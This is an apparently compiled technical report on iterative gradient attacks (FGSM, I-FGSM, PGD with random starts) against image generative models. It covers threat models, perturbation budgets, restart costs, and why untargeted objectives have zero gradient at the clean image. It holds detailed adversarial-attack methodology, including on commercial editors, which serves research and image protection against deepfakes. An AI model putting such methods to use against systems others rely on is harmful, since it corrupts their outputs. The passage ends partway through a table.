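# Iterative gradient attacks with random starts on image generative models

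## The models, the attacker and the allowed change

An adversarial attack on an image model is a small change to an input image, chosen so that the model fails on the changed image although it works on the original. Researchers first studied such changes on classifiers, which label images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known example in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a change too faint for a person to notice. Generative models, which output an image instead of a label, have the same weakness. Under attack, a model that should reproduce a handwritten four can return a zero, and an editing tool that should move two men from a tennis match to a wedding can return a picture that clearly doesn't look like a photograph.

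The usual way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in many small steps, often starting from a random point close to the original. Each step follows the model's gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise or lower a chosen score. The attacker is whoever adds the change, the model user is whoever then runs the generative model on the changed image, and either may be in the right.

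### Where an image enters a generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a latent code z, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixel values, and the decoder turns z back into an image. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) used codes of 50 numbers for handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and codes of 2,048 numbers for small colour photographs of faces, which have 12,288 values each. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the model draws the number from that distribution, though Kos and colleagues mostly skipped the draw and used the mean. Training encourages accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that similar codes decode to similar images. An attacker who can alter x can therefore change z, and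 with it the decoder's output.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. ("Adversarial" refers here to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks.) In the basic design, which Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe in their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, the generator starts from a random latent code, so there is no input picture to tamper with. In an image-translation GAN, the generator G receives a photograph x and returns an altered version y. In many face-manipulation systems it also receives a conditioning class c, which selects the alteration, so y = G(x, c). *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) used a copy of the face editor StarGAN with five such classes: black hair, blond hair, brown hair, gender and age.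 The attacker controls x, but the model user picks c, usually later, so the attacker may have to guess it.

Latent diffusion models came next, and they also contain an autoencoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an encoder that first shrinks the image to a latent code z, which keeps the image's two-dimensional layout at a lower resolution. A noising process then degrades the code step by step according to zₜ₊₁ = a·zₜ + b·n, where n is fresh Gaussian noise and a and b are fixed for that step. A third network, the denoiser, learns to predict the noise so that the model can remove it, and the decoder turns the cleaned code into an image. A text prompt steers the denoiser at every step.

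When the model makes a picture from nothing, it starts from pure noise, so again the attacker has nothing to tamper with. An edit instead starts from the noised latent code of the user's own picture, sometimes with a mask that freezes part of it, as Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) explain in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. A perturbation to that picture therefore passes through the encoder and affects every denoising step. The attacker can target the latent code alone or the finished image. Targeting the finished image is harder because the gradient has to travel back through the repeated denoising.

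A model user may also take the slower route of fine-tuning a diffusion model on a handful of pictures of one person, or of one painter's work, and then generating new images from a text prompt alone. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from editing in *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*. In fine-tuning, the attacker's perturbed pictures are training data, and the damage has to survive the training.

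Recent editors handle the reference picture differently. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used by Flux Kontext, a transformer-based editor. It encodes the picture, divides the code into tokens and places them beside the tokens of the image being generated, so that the reference can influence the new image throughout the computation. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels. In one full-body photograph examined in the paper, the face took up 49 of those tokens, so an attack that averages over the whole picture can score well on its own objective while barely affecting the face.

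In all these cases the generative model is the target. A separate and larger literature, outside the scope of this report, uses generative models as tools to attack other systems. For example, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations that fool a classifier in the latent space of the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an openly released latent diffusion model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists six roles for a diffusion model in an attack, and the model is the victim in only one of them. The four papers the survey lists under that role concern language models.

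### Sabotage and protection

Kos and colleagues invented a scenario to explain why someone might attack a VAE. A sender and a receiver save bandwidth by sharing a VAE and transmitting only latent codes. The attacker, who has a copy of the same VAE, puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture, encodes it and sends the code, and the receiver's decoder outputs a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. The same attack would work on codes that are stored and decoded later, for instance in a surveillance system that saves its video as latent codes for later analysis. The scenario is somewhat contrived, and they did not attack any compression scheme that people had proposed for real use, but it resembles ordinary sabotage in that an outsider corrupts a system that others rely on.

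In most later work, the attacker is the owner of the picture, or somebody acting for the owner, and the perturbation is protective. Ruiz and colleagues perturb a person's photograph so that a face-manipulation network produces a spoiled output. Salman and colleagues "immunize" a picture before its owner posts it, aiming only to make malicious edits harder, since a determined forger could still use Photoshop.

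Peng and colleagues call the owner the "defender" and the model user the "attacker", as do several other papers on protection. If the attacker is instead whoever adds the perturbation, a defence is anything that keeps the generative model working despite the perturbation, and it can be used for good or ill. Training an encoder to withstand perturbed inputs would help the sender and receiver of the kitten. The same training, or a filter that strips perturbations from an image before the model receives it, would also help someone who wants to put a stranger's face into a scene without permission.

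The people who build a model and the people who run it don't always want the same thing either. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) considers a provider that alters an open-weight model before release so that protective perturbations work better on it, while unprotected pictures come out as usual. The model user may then change the weights back towards normal behaviour, which counts as the defence in this setting.

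### How much may change

The perturbation δ is the difference between the changed image and the clean one, so the model receives x + δ. Without some limit on δ the attacker could simply swap the picture for another. The limit is the budget ε, and it needs a way of measuring size. Two norms do most of the work:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

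Image files usually store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and programs commonly rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, about 0.031 on the rescaled range, lets each value move by at most 8 levels. A red value of 120 may end up between 112 and 128, and a value of 3 between 0 and 11, because it cannot go below zero. All the values may change by the full 8 levels at once. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and if each one moves by 8 levels, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 27.8 on the 0 to 1 scale.

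An ℓ2 distance means little by itself, since it grows with the size of the picture. Kos and colleagues report a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.96 for one attack on handwritten digits and 9.78 for the same kind of attack on faces. The distance for faces is about three times as large, but the root-mean-square change per value is smaller, at 0.088 against 0.105 for the digits. If their values run from 0 to 1, both changes are about three times the largest that a limit of 8/255 per value permits. Kos and colleagues set no hard limit on the distance, and instead added it as a penalty to the quantity that the attack minimises.

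The pixel scale also matters for ℓ∞ budgets. Ruiz and colleagues mostly use ε = 0.05, which is nearly 13 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a little over 6 if they run from −1 to 1, as they do in some image networks. Comparing budgets across papers therefore requires knowing the scale each one uses.

A budget only approximates how visible a change is to a person. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) gives every method in its comparison the same budget of 12/255 and still measures visibility separately, with one score based on pixel differences (PSNR) and one based on the features of a trained network (LPIPS). Peng and colleagues note that Glaze, a tool that protects painters' styles, limits LPIPS directly instead of a pixel norm. Visibility matters more to an owner than to a saboteur, who only needs to escape notice, because an owner such as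 a painter has to show the perturbed picture on her own website.

### What the attacker knows

Ruiz and colleagues distinguish three levels of access that suit generative models. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and any defences in place. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not how its user processes the picture beforehand, for example whether they blur it. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can send chosen inputs to the model and see the outputs. Sun and colleagues add a "partial" black-box attacker, who cannot see the parameters but can reach something besides the output, such as the latent code.

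PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's parameters. An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradient from many queries, or run PGD on a surrogate, a similar model whose parameters are available, and hope that the result transfers. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the query approach takes thousands of calls per image on commercial editors, at 15 to 30 seconds a call, and costs over 50 dollars per image. The surrogate approach often fails. In *MIRAGE*'s tests, earlier protective perturbations had very little effect on the editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI. The paper's comparison is not disinterested, because it proposes a rival method that makes the company's moderation filter refuse the picture instead of targeting the generator. But the companies do not release those models, so an owner who wants protection from them has to work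 in the black-box setting.

A saboteur with a copy of the target model can test the perturbed image before using it. The owner is in a worse position because they must publish the image before the model user acts. In the threat model of *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), the owner tunes the perturbation on one editor, and the model user can then clean the image or use a different editor. A white-box result for a protective perturbation therefore assumes that the model user runs the same model the owner used to tune it.

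### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A generative model has no label to flip, and almost any change to the input alters some pixels of the output, so the attacker has to choose a distance and then a threshold beyond which the output counts as a failure. Ruiz and colleagues write the problem as

maximise L(G(x + δ), r) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L is the distance and r is a reference image. With r = G(x), the output for the clean picture, the attack is untargeted and pushes the result away from what the model would have produced. A targeted attack minimises the same distance to an r of the attacker's choosing. Both versions also work on latent codes, with the encoder in place of G.

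The threshold is a matter of judgement. Ruiz and colleagues looked at damaged faces in order of distance, found the damage very noticeable at an ℓ2 error of 0.05 or more, and counted every such output as disrupted. Kos and colleagues wanted the output to show a particular wrong digit, so they trained a classifier on the latent codes to count successful attacks. The classifier was easier to fool than the VAE. One attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and every error was the intended digit, but many of the reconstructions did not show that digit. Kos and colleagues therefore had to encode the reconstructions again and classify the new latent codes.

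Diffusion models add their own randomness, so tests of attacks on them need a control. Salman and colleagues used SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, to compare edits of protected pictures with edits of the clean originals. Their attack on the encoder lowered the score to 0.58. Random noise of the same strength lowered it to 0.75 without stopping the editing at all, so more than half of the apparent damage would have occurred without any attack.

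Even if the edit of a protected picture differs greatly from the edit of the clean one, it may still be the forgery that the model user asked for. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which a fully protected picture yields a noisy output unrelated to the original. It finds that in most of its tests the editor instead produced a good image that followed the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues count a protection as successful when the requested edit does not happen to the person shown. Their own method makes the editor return a copy of the input, which meets their criterion but fails the 2025 paper's standard because a copy is closely related to the original. Success rates in this field are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

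## The iterative attack and its random start, step by step

The methods for maximising L(G(x + δ), r) within the budget come from attacks on classifiers. Those attacks raise the classifier's loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The same updates work on any differentiable score, so J(x) below stands for either the classifier's loss or L.

The gradient ∇J(x) gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which J rises as that value rises. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network, and the number of backward passes is a convenient measure of how much computation an attack requires.

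### One full step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs a single pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss near the image by a straight-line approximation,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g = ∇J(x).

Each term in the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can treat the values separately: raise a value by ε if its gradient is positive, lower it by ε if the gradient is negative. That gives

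x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The approximated loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve. The sum grows with the number of pixel values even though no value moves by more than ε, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such faint changes are so effective. A random start does very little damage by itself because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. In a picture with 786,432 values and equally large gradients everywhere, the FGSM rise is nearly 900 times the typical effect of moving each value up or down by ε at random.

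For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the FGSM direction is exactly the best one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so a direction that is right at x may be wrong a few levels away. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stayed between about 63 and 69% even as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 levels.

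### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the full step into small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method, or I-FGSM, is

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ))),

where α is the step size and Clip returns every value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 255. They used steps of one level and took ε + 4 or 1.25ε of them, whichever was smaller, which makes 10 steps for ε = 8. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, I-FGSM produced better adversarial images than FGSM for budgets below 48 levels.

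Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update but began at a random point in the allowed region:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε].

This method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The projection replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget the region is a box, so projection clips each value separately. Under an ℓ2 budget, projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever its ℓ2 norm exceeds ε. The method is called "descent" even though an untargeted attack increases J, because increasing J is the same as decreasing −J.

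In pseudocode, with R runs of k steps each:

```
best ← none
repeat R times:
    δ ← uniform random in [−ε, ε] for every value
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x
    repeat k times:
        J ← L(G(x + δ), r)
        g ← gradient of J with respect to the image
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)            (minus if targeted)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)             (project onto the budget)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x    (keep pixels valid)
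    if L(G(x + δ), r) beats best, keep δ   (lower wins if targeted)
return x + best δ
```

Setting the first δ to zero and R to 1 gives I-FGSM. Also setting k = 1 and α = ε gives FGSM.

With ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random offset is +5, the step size is 2, and the first three gradient signs are +, + and −, the value starts at 105 and moves to 107. The second step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, and the third step lowers it to 106. With the same signs, I-FGSM would go from 100 to 102, 104 and back to 102, and FGSM would jump straight to 108. In a real attack, the signs would often differ between the methods because each computes its gradients at different images.

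A sign step has the full length α however small the gradient is, unless the gradient is exactly zero. Near a peak the value therefore moves back and forth, and the attacker may do better to keep the best image found than the last one. The random offset is usually not a whole number, so an owner who wants to publish the picture as an ordinary image file must also round the result to whole levels. With ε = 8, rounding cannot exceed the budget because the limits are whole numbers too.

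### How far the steps can reach

A corner of the allowed region is a perturbation with every value at +ε or −ε. If J were linear, its maximum over the region would be at a corner, and FGSM would reach it in one step. An iterative attack can move each value by at most kα in k steps. From the clean image, every limit is ε away, so the attack can reach any corner if kα ≥ ε. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues state this condition for I-FGSM in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). But a random start may put a value at −ε when its best setting is +ε, so reaching every corner from every start requires kα ≥ 2ε. With ε = 8 and α = 2, the attack needs four steps from the clean image and up to eight from a random start.

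Published settings do not always meet the stricter condition. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and 7 steps of 2 levels. These steps can move a value by at most 14 levels, but crossing the full range takes 16. A value that starts below −6 therefore cannot reach +8, and a uniform random start puts one value in eight there. Their hardest test used 20 steps, which is more than enough. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. These steps can move a value by at most 0.4 across a range of 0.6, so up to a third of the values could fall short. Far fewer probably do, because Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. If the attack clips to valid values, such a pixel can move in only one direction, so its whole range is 0.3, which is within the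 attack's reach.

Adding a random start to a short attack can weaken it. For ε = 8, Kurakin and colleagues would use 10 steps of one level each. With a random start, three in eight pixel values would then begin too far from a given limit (+8 or −8) to reach it. A fair comparison of clean and random starts has to give both attacks enough steps.

Even with enough steps to cross the region, a value crosses it only if its gradient mostly keeps the same sign on the way. A larger α lets a value move farther in the same number of steps but leaves it fewer places to stop. With α = 8 and ε = 8, a value that starts at 100 can only be 92, 100 or 108.

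### What restarts cost

A random start needs no extra gradients, because k steps take k gradients wherever they begin. Restarts multiply the computation, since R runs take R × k gradients, plus a forward pass at the end of each run to compare the results. Mądry and colleagues tested several combinations of k and R on an MNIST classifier that they had trained to resist PGD. It labelled 98.8% of the clean digits correctly.

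| Attack | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Lengthening a single run from 40 to 100 steps took 60 more gradients and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Running the 40-step attack 20 times took 760 more gradients and lowered it by 2.8 points. Longer runs therefore lowered accuracy more per gradient here, although restarts still helped with 100-step runs. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) claims more generally that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because restarts search more of the region. Its attack draws each new start at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far,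 so later starts are closer to the image as the results improve.

Adversarial training is an exception. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a training batch, since the same image comes up again later and gets a new random start then. An attacker on a diffusion model has a different reason to limit restarts. If each gradient has to be backpropagated through repeated denoising steps, one run already takes a lot of compute, and 20 runs take 20 times as much.

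### Many peaks of similar height

The usual argument for random starts comes from Mądry and colleagues, who studied how the loss varies inside the budget. A deep network's loss has many local maxima, points where any small move lowers the loss, and an attack could easily get stuck on a poor one. They examined MNIST and CIFAR10 classifiers, some trained ordinarily and some adversarially. For each image they plotted, they ran PGD 20 times from uniformly random points, and the loss rose fairly steadily and soon levelled off. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset, each time until the loss stopped rising.

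The final losses lay close together, with no outliers, but the perturbations that produced them were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. So the start largely determined which perturbation PGD found but barely affected the loss it reached. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima, though they conceded that even this many runs might have missed isolated higher peaks.

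This is a slightly odd argument for starting at random, because if all the starts lead to about the same loss, an attacker has little to gain from trying several. Every run in the study began at a random point, so the study does not show that a random start works better than starting from the clean image. Its main use was to show that one PGD run on these classifiers is fairly representative, which matters when someone calls a model robust because PGD failed on it. The extra success from 20 runs in the table does not contradict this, because an image counts as misclassified if any run changes its label, and a small difference in loss can be enough when the label is already close to changing.

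The study does not establish how generative models behave. Its images were tiny, with at most 3,072 values each, and a classifier's loss normally has a usable gradient at the clean image, whereas some generative objectives have none there. Two perturbations that give a classifier the same high loss also both leave little probability on the correct label, but two that push an edited photograph equally far from its reference may damage different parts of it, such as the background and the face. An owner who cares about the face might therefore still want several runs to choose from, even if the final distances clustered as tightly in a generator as the losses did in these classifiers.

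### When the gradient at the data point misleads

Tramèr and colleagues had another reason to move away from the clean image before computing a gradient. They found that training a classifier on single-step perturbations doesn't always make it robust. The classifier may instead learn a loss surface that curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there points in a poor direction. FGSM then fails even though harmful perturbations remain within the budget, a problem usually called gradient masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows this developing in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on FGSM images. Early in training, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did, but by the end it raised the loss far less.

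A model still has a gradient after single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues compared two versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and found that the average gradient was longer in the version trained this way (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10). But its single-step perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the one found by a multi-step attack. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary model.

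Their remedy, R+FGSM, takes a random step before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(n), where n is Gaussian noise,
x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′)).

The two moves together never exceed ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues set α = ε/2. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 first moves to 96 or 104, and if its gradient is then positive, it ends at 100 or 108. About half of the values finish where they began. If the loss were linear, R+FGSM would on average raise it only half as much as FGSM does. When R+FGSM does better than FGSM, the gradient at the random point must therefore have been much more useful than the gradient at the original image.

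The attack with a random first step did better on ImageNet, in a variant that pushes the classifier towards its least likely label. With a budget of 16/256, the ordinary single-step attack gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 26.6%, not much above its 22.0% on clean images. Adding the random step raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps from the clean image took twice as much gradient computation but reached only 58.3%, so for this model a first step with a random sign for each pixel worked better than one that followed the gradient. The two-step attack was stronger against the other four models, but the random step improved the single-step attack on all five, including three without any adversarial training.

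The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR10 are less favourable. Adding a small random perturbation before FGSM lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 27.5% to 19.6%. Against the same architecture trained on FGSM images, where it should have helped most, it made almost no difference (90.4% instead of 90.9%), while seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to zero. Against the PGD-trained network it weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 51.7% to 55.9%. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise finds that a random start helps to prevent gradient masking during one-step training but makes a one-step attack weaker. This fits the arithmetic above, since a random step wastes part of the perturbation budget if the gradient at the clean image is already good.

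*Fast is better than free* (2020) replaces the random signs with a uniform draw from the whole budget, then takes a full step of ε. After clipping, this raises a linear loss three quarters as much as FGSM does, instead of half as much. When the paper tested the two changes separately in adversarial training on MNIST, the uniform draw accounted for most of the improvement, and the full step did not seem to help on its own.

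An iterative attack depends less on any of this, since its later steps can correct a bad first step. Tramèr and colleagues found that the random step in R+FGSM made perturbations less likely to transfer to other classifiers, which is a further drawback for an owner who must tune a perturbation on a surrogate model.

### Two meanings of PGD

Papers use the name PGD for attacks with and without a random start. Mądry and colleagues introduce it as a multi-step variant of FGSM, with an update formula that has no random start, and mention the random start when they describe their experiments. The same ambiguity appears in software libraries. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes PGD as the basic iterative method restarted from many points, but the library's code lets the user switch off the initial random perturbation.

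The PGD formula in *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), another library of attacks, includes a uniform random start, but the example call below it turns the start off. That call takes two steps of 4/255 with a budget of 8/255, just enough to reach any corner of the allowed region from the clean image. With the random start on, half of the values could start too far from a given limit to reach it. Anyone who copied the example and reported a PGD attack would have run I-FGSM instead.

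Random starts also differ in size. The attack Kim lists for TRADES, an adversarial training method, starts by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is about a quarter of one 8-bit pixel level, so it moves the starting point off the clean image but is far too small to explore the region around it.

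## Why some attacks cannot begin at the clean image

The tiny random start in the TRADES attack moves the image off a point where the attack would otherwise be stuck. The same problem affects many untargeted attacks on generative models, which maximise the squared distance between the output for the perturbed picture and the output for the clean one:

L(δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

The loss L is the squared distance between the outputs of f for the clean and perturbed images. These outputs are latent codes if f is an encoder and finished images if f is the whole model. When the perturbation δ is zero, the two outputs are identical and L is zero. A squared distance can't be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient. I-FGSM therefore adds α · sign(0) = 0 to every pixel value at every step and returns the clean image however long it runs. FGSM fails in the same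 way because its single step is also zero.

Attacks on classifiers can usually begin at the clean image, because even a correct prediction leaves a little probability on the other labels, so the loss has a nonzero gradient there.

### The loss close to the clean image

The Jacobian J of f at x is a matrix with one row for each output value and one column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that input rises. For an encoder that turns 784 pixels into a code of 50 numbers, like the one Kos and colleagues attacked, J has 50 rows and 784 columns. If δ is small,

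f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, and so L(δ) ≈ ‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, use the same approximation for their untargeted attack on an encoder.

The gradient of this expression is 2JᵀJδ, which is zero at δ = 0 but usually not elsewhere. The loss is also the same for δ and −δ, so an attack that starts at the clean image needs some other way to choose between them.

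An eigenvector v of JᵀJ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so JᵀJv = λv. A perturbation of length ρ along v gives a loss of λρ², so the sensitive directions are those with a large eigenvalue λ. With only 50 outputs, at most 50 of the 784 eigenvalues can be above zero, so a perturbation along any of the other 734 eigenvectors leaves the code unchanged in this approximation.

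A random start almost certainly has some component along a sensitive direction, which is enough to produce a gradient. It does little damage by itself. Random noise of length ρ causes an average loss of ρ² times the mean of all the eigenvalues, most of which may be zero, while the best perturbation of that length causes a loss of ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. Consistent with this, *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, by Yeh, Chen and colleagues, found that adding random noise to the inputs of image-translation GANs had little effect on the output, yet the same networks failed badly under PGD.

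### Turning towards the most sensitive direction

When the budget limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation δ, one step of gradient ascent with step size η replaces δ by δ + 2ηJᵀJδ, and the attack then rescales the result to length ε. The step multiplies the component of δ along each eigenvector of JᵀJ by 1 + 2ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest. Rescaling multiplies all the components by the same factor, which keeps their proportions the same. After enough steps, the perturbation points almost entirely along the top eigenvector.

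This is close to power iteration, a standard method that finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. Power iteration works from any start that isn't exactly perpendicular to the top eigenvector. A random start almost never is, but in a large image it may be close. With 3,072 pixel values, the start's component along the top eigenvector is typically about 1.8% of its length. If the top eigenvalue is at least twice as large as any other, six multiplications are enough for a component of that size to outweigh all the others combined. It can take far longer if the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal.

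Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, prove that the top eigenvector is the best direction for a small ℓ2 attack on a VAE's encoder. Their encoder draws its code at random, as μ(x) + n·σ(x), where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and n standard Gaussian noise. Averaging JᵀJ over the noise gives

JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ,

with one Jacobian for the mean and one for the standard deviation. Maximising the quadratic for a fixed length of δ then leads directly to the eigenvector equation.

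Khan and Storkey tested the result by taking a single step along the top eigenvector, without gradient ascent, on VAEs for handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes, and faces. In their examples, the inputs look almost unchanged, but the reconstructions differ clearly from the originals at the smaller of two step sizes and are much worse at the larger. The proof covers only untargeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget, as they acknowledge. It also relies on the linear approximation, which may be poor by the time a reconstruction has visibly changed.

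The direction that moves the latent code most may not be the one that moves the finished picture most, since the decoder may be very sensitive to changes in some parts of the code and barely sensitive to changes in others. Khan and Storkey account for this in a second version, which multiplies the encoder's Jacobian by the decoder's. An attacker who cares about the picture would want the top eigenvector of that combined matrix.

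### The same argument in classifier training

The zero gradient had already come up in two methods for training classifiers. The earlier one, virtual adversarial training (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017, *Virtual Adversarial Training*), was designed partly for pictures without labels. For each picture, it looks for the small perturbation that changes the classifier's predicted probabilities the most, then trains the classifier so that this perturbation changes them less. Without a label, the only available reference is the classifier's own prediction for the clean picture, so the gradient there is always zero.

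Miyato and colleagues also expand the loss to second order and look for the top eigenvector, in their case of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. For a picture with 3,072 values, H has more than 9 million entries, so they avoid computing it. They draw a random direction d of length 1, move 0.000001 along it from the clean picture, and compute the gradient there with one backward pass. Because the gradient at the clean picture is zero, this new gradient is approximately proportional to Hd.

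One round was enough for good results, which surprised them. They also trained classifiers with zero rounds, using purely random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, these classifiers had an error rate of 18.56%, compared with 14.87% for the full method. These errors are on clean test images, so they measure how much the direction helped training and are only indirect evidence of its strength as an attack.

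*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, which also penalises the difference between a classifier's predictions for a clean and a perturbed picture. Zhang and colleagues add tiny Gaussian noise to the clean picture because, they explain, this difference has a global minimum there and its gradient is zero. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they then take ordinary sign steps under an ℓ∞ budget, where the power-iteration argument no longer applies.

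### How sign steps can end at the wrong corner

A model with two pixel values is enough to show the difference. Let JᵀJ have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that

L(δ) = 2δ₁² + 2δ₁δ₂ + 2δ₂²,

with gradient (4δ₁ + 2δ₂, 2δ₁ + 4δ₂). The budget is ε = 0.05 per value and the step size is α = 0.01. From (0, 0) the gradient is (0, 0) and the attack never moves.

The gradient at (0.03, −0.02) is (0.08, −0.02), with signs + and −, so the attack moves to (0.04, −0.03), then to (0.05, −0.04), and ends at the corner (0.05, −0.05) with a loss of 0.005. The gradient at (0.03, −0.01) is (0.10, 0.02), and both signs are positive. From there the attack moves to (0.04, 0), then to (0.05, 0.01), and reaches (0.05, 0.05) after six steps, with a loss of 0.015. The two starts have the same initial loss, 0.0014, and differ by one step in one pixel, but the second ends with three times the loss of the first.

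More steps would not improve the first run's result. At (0.05, −0.05) the gradient is (0.1, −0.1), which points out of the allowed region, so projection returns the attack to the same corner each time. A restart can help. If the attacker draws starts uniformly from the whole region, one in four leads to a poor corner, and two independent runs both end at a poor corner only one time in 16.

An ℓ2 attack would escape from the first start too. The matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying (0.03, −0.02) repeatedly by the matrix gives (0.04, −0.01), (0.07, 0.02) and (0.16, 0.11), and the last of these, after rescaling, is close to the better direction. Sign steps discard the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which make this escape possible. The first gradient was four times as large for one pixel as for the other, but the attack moved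 both by the same amount.

With N pixel values, the region has 2ᴺ corners, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. The threefold difference comes from the numbers chosen for this example and may be different in real models. In the classifiers that Mądry and colleagues studied, the many maxima had nearly the same loss.

### Which objectives need a start away from the clean image

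The zero gradient depends on the reference. For any reference r, write e = f(x) − r for the gap between the clean output and the reference. Close to the clean image,

L(δ) ≈ ‖e + Jδ‖²,

and the gradient at δ = 0 is 2Jᵀe. It vanishes if e is zero, which happens when the reference is the model's own clean output. (It also vanishes if no small change to the input can alter the output along e, but that should be rare.)

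| What the attack does | Gap e at the clean image | Needs a non-zero start? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes an output, latent code or prediction away from the model's own clean result | Zero | Yes |
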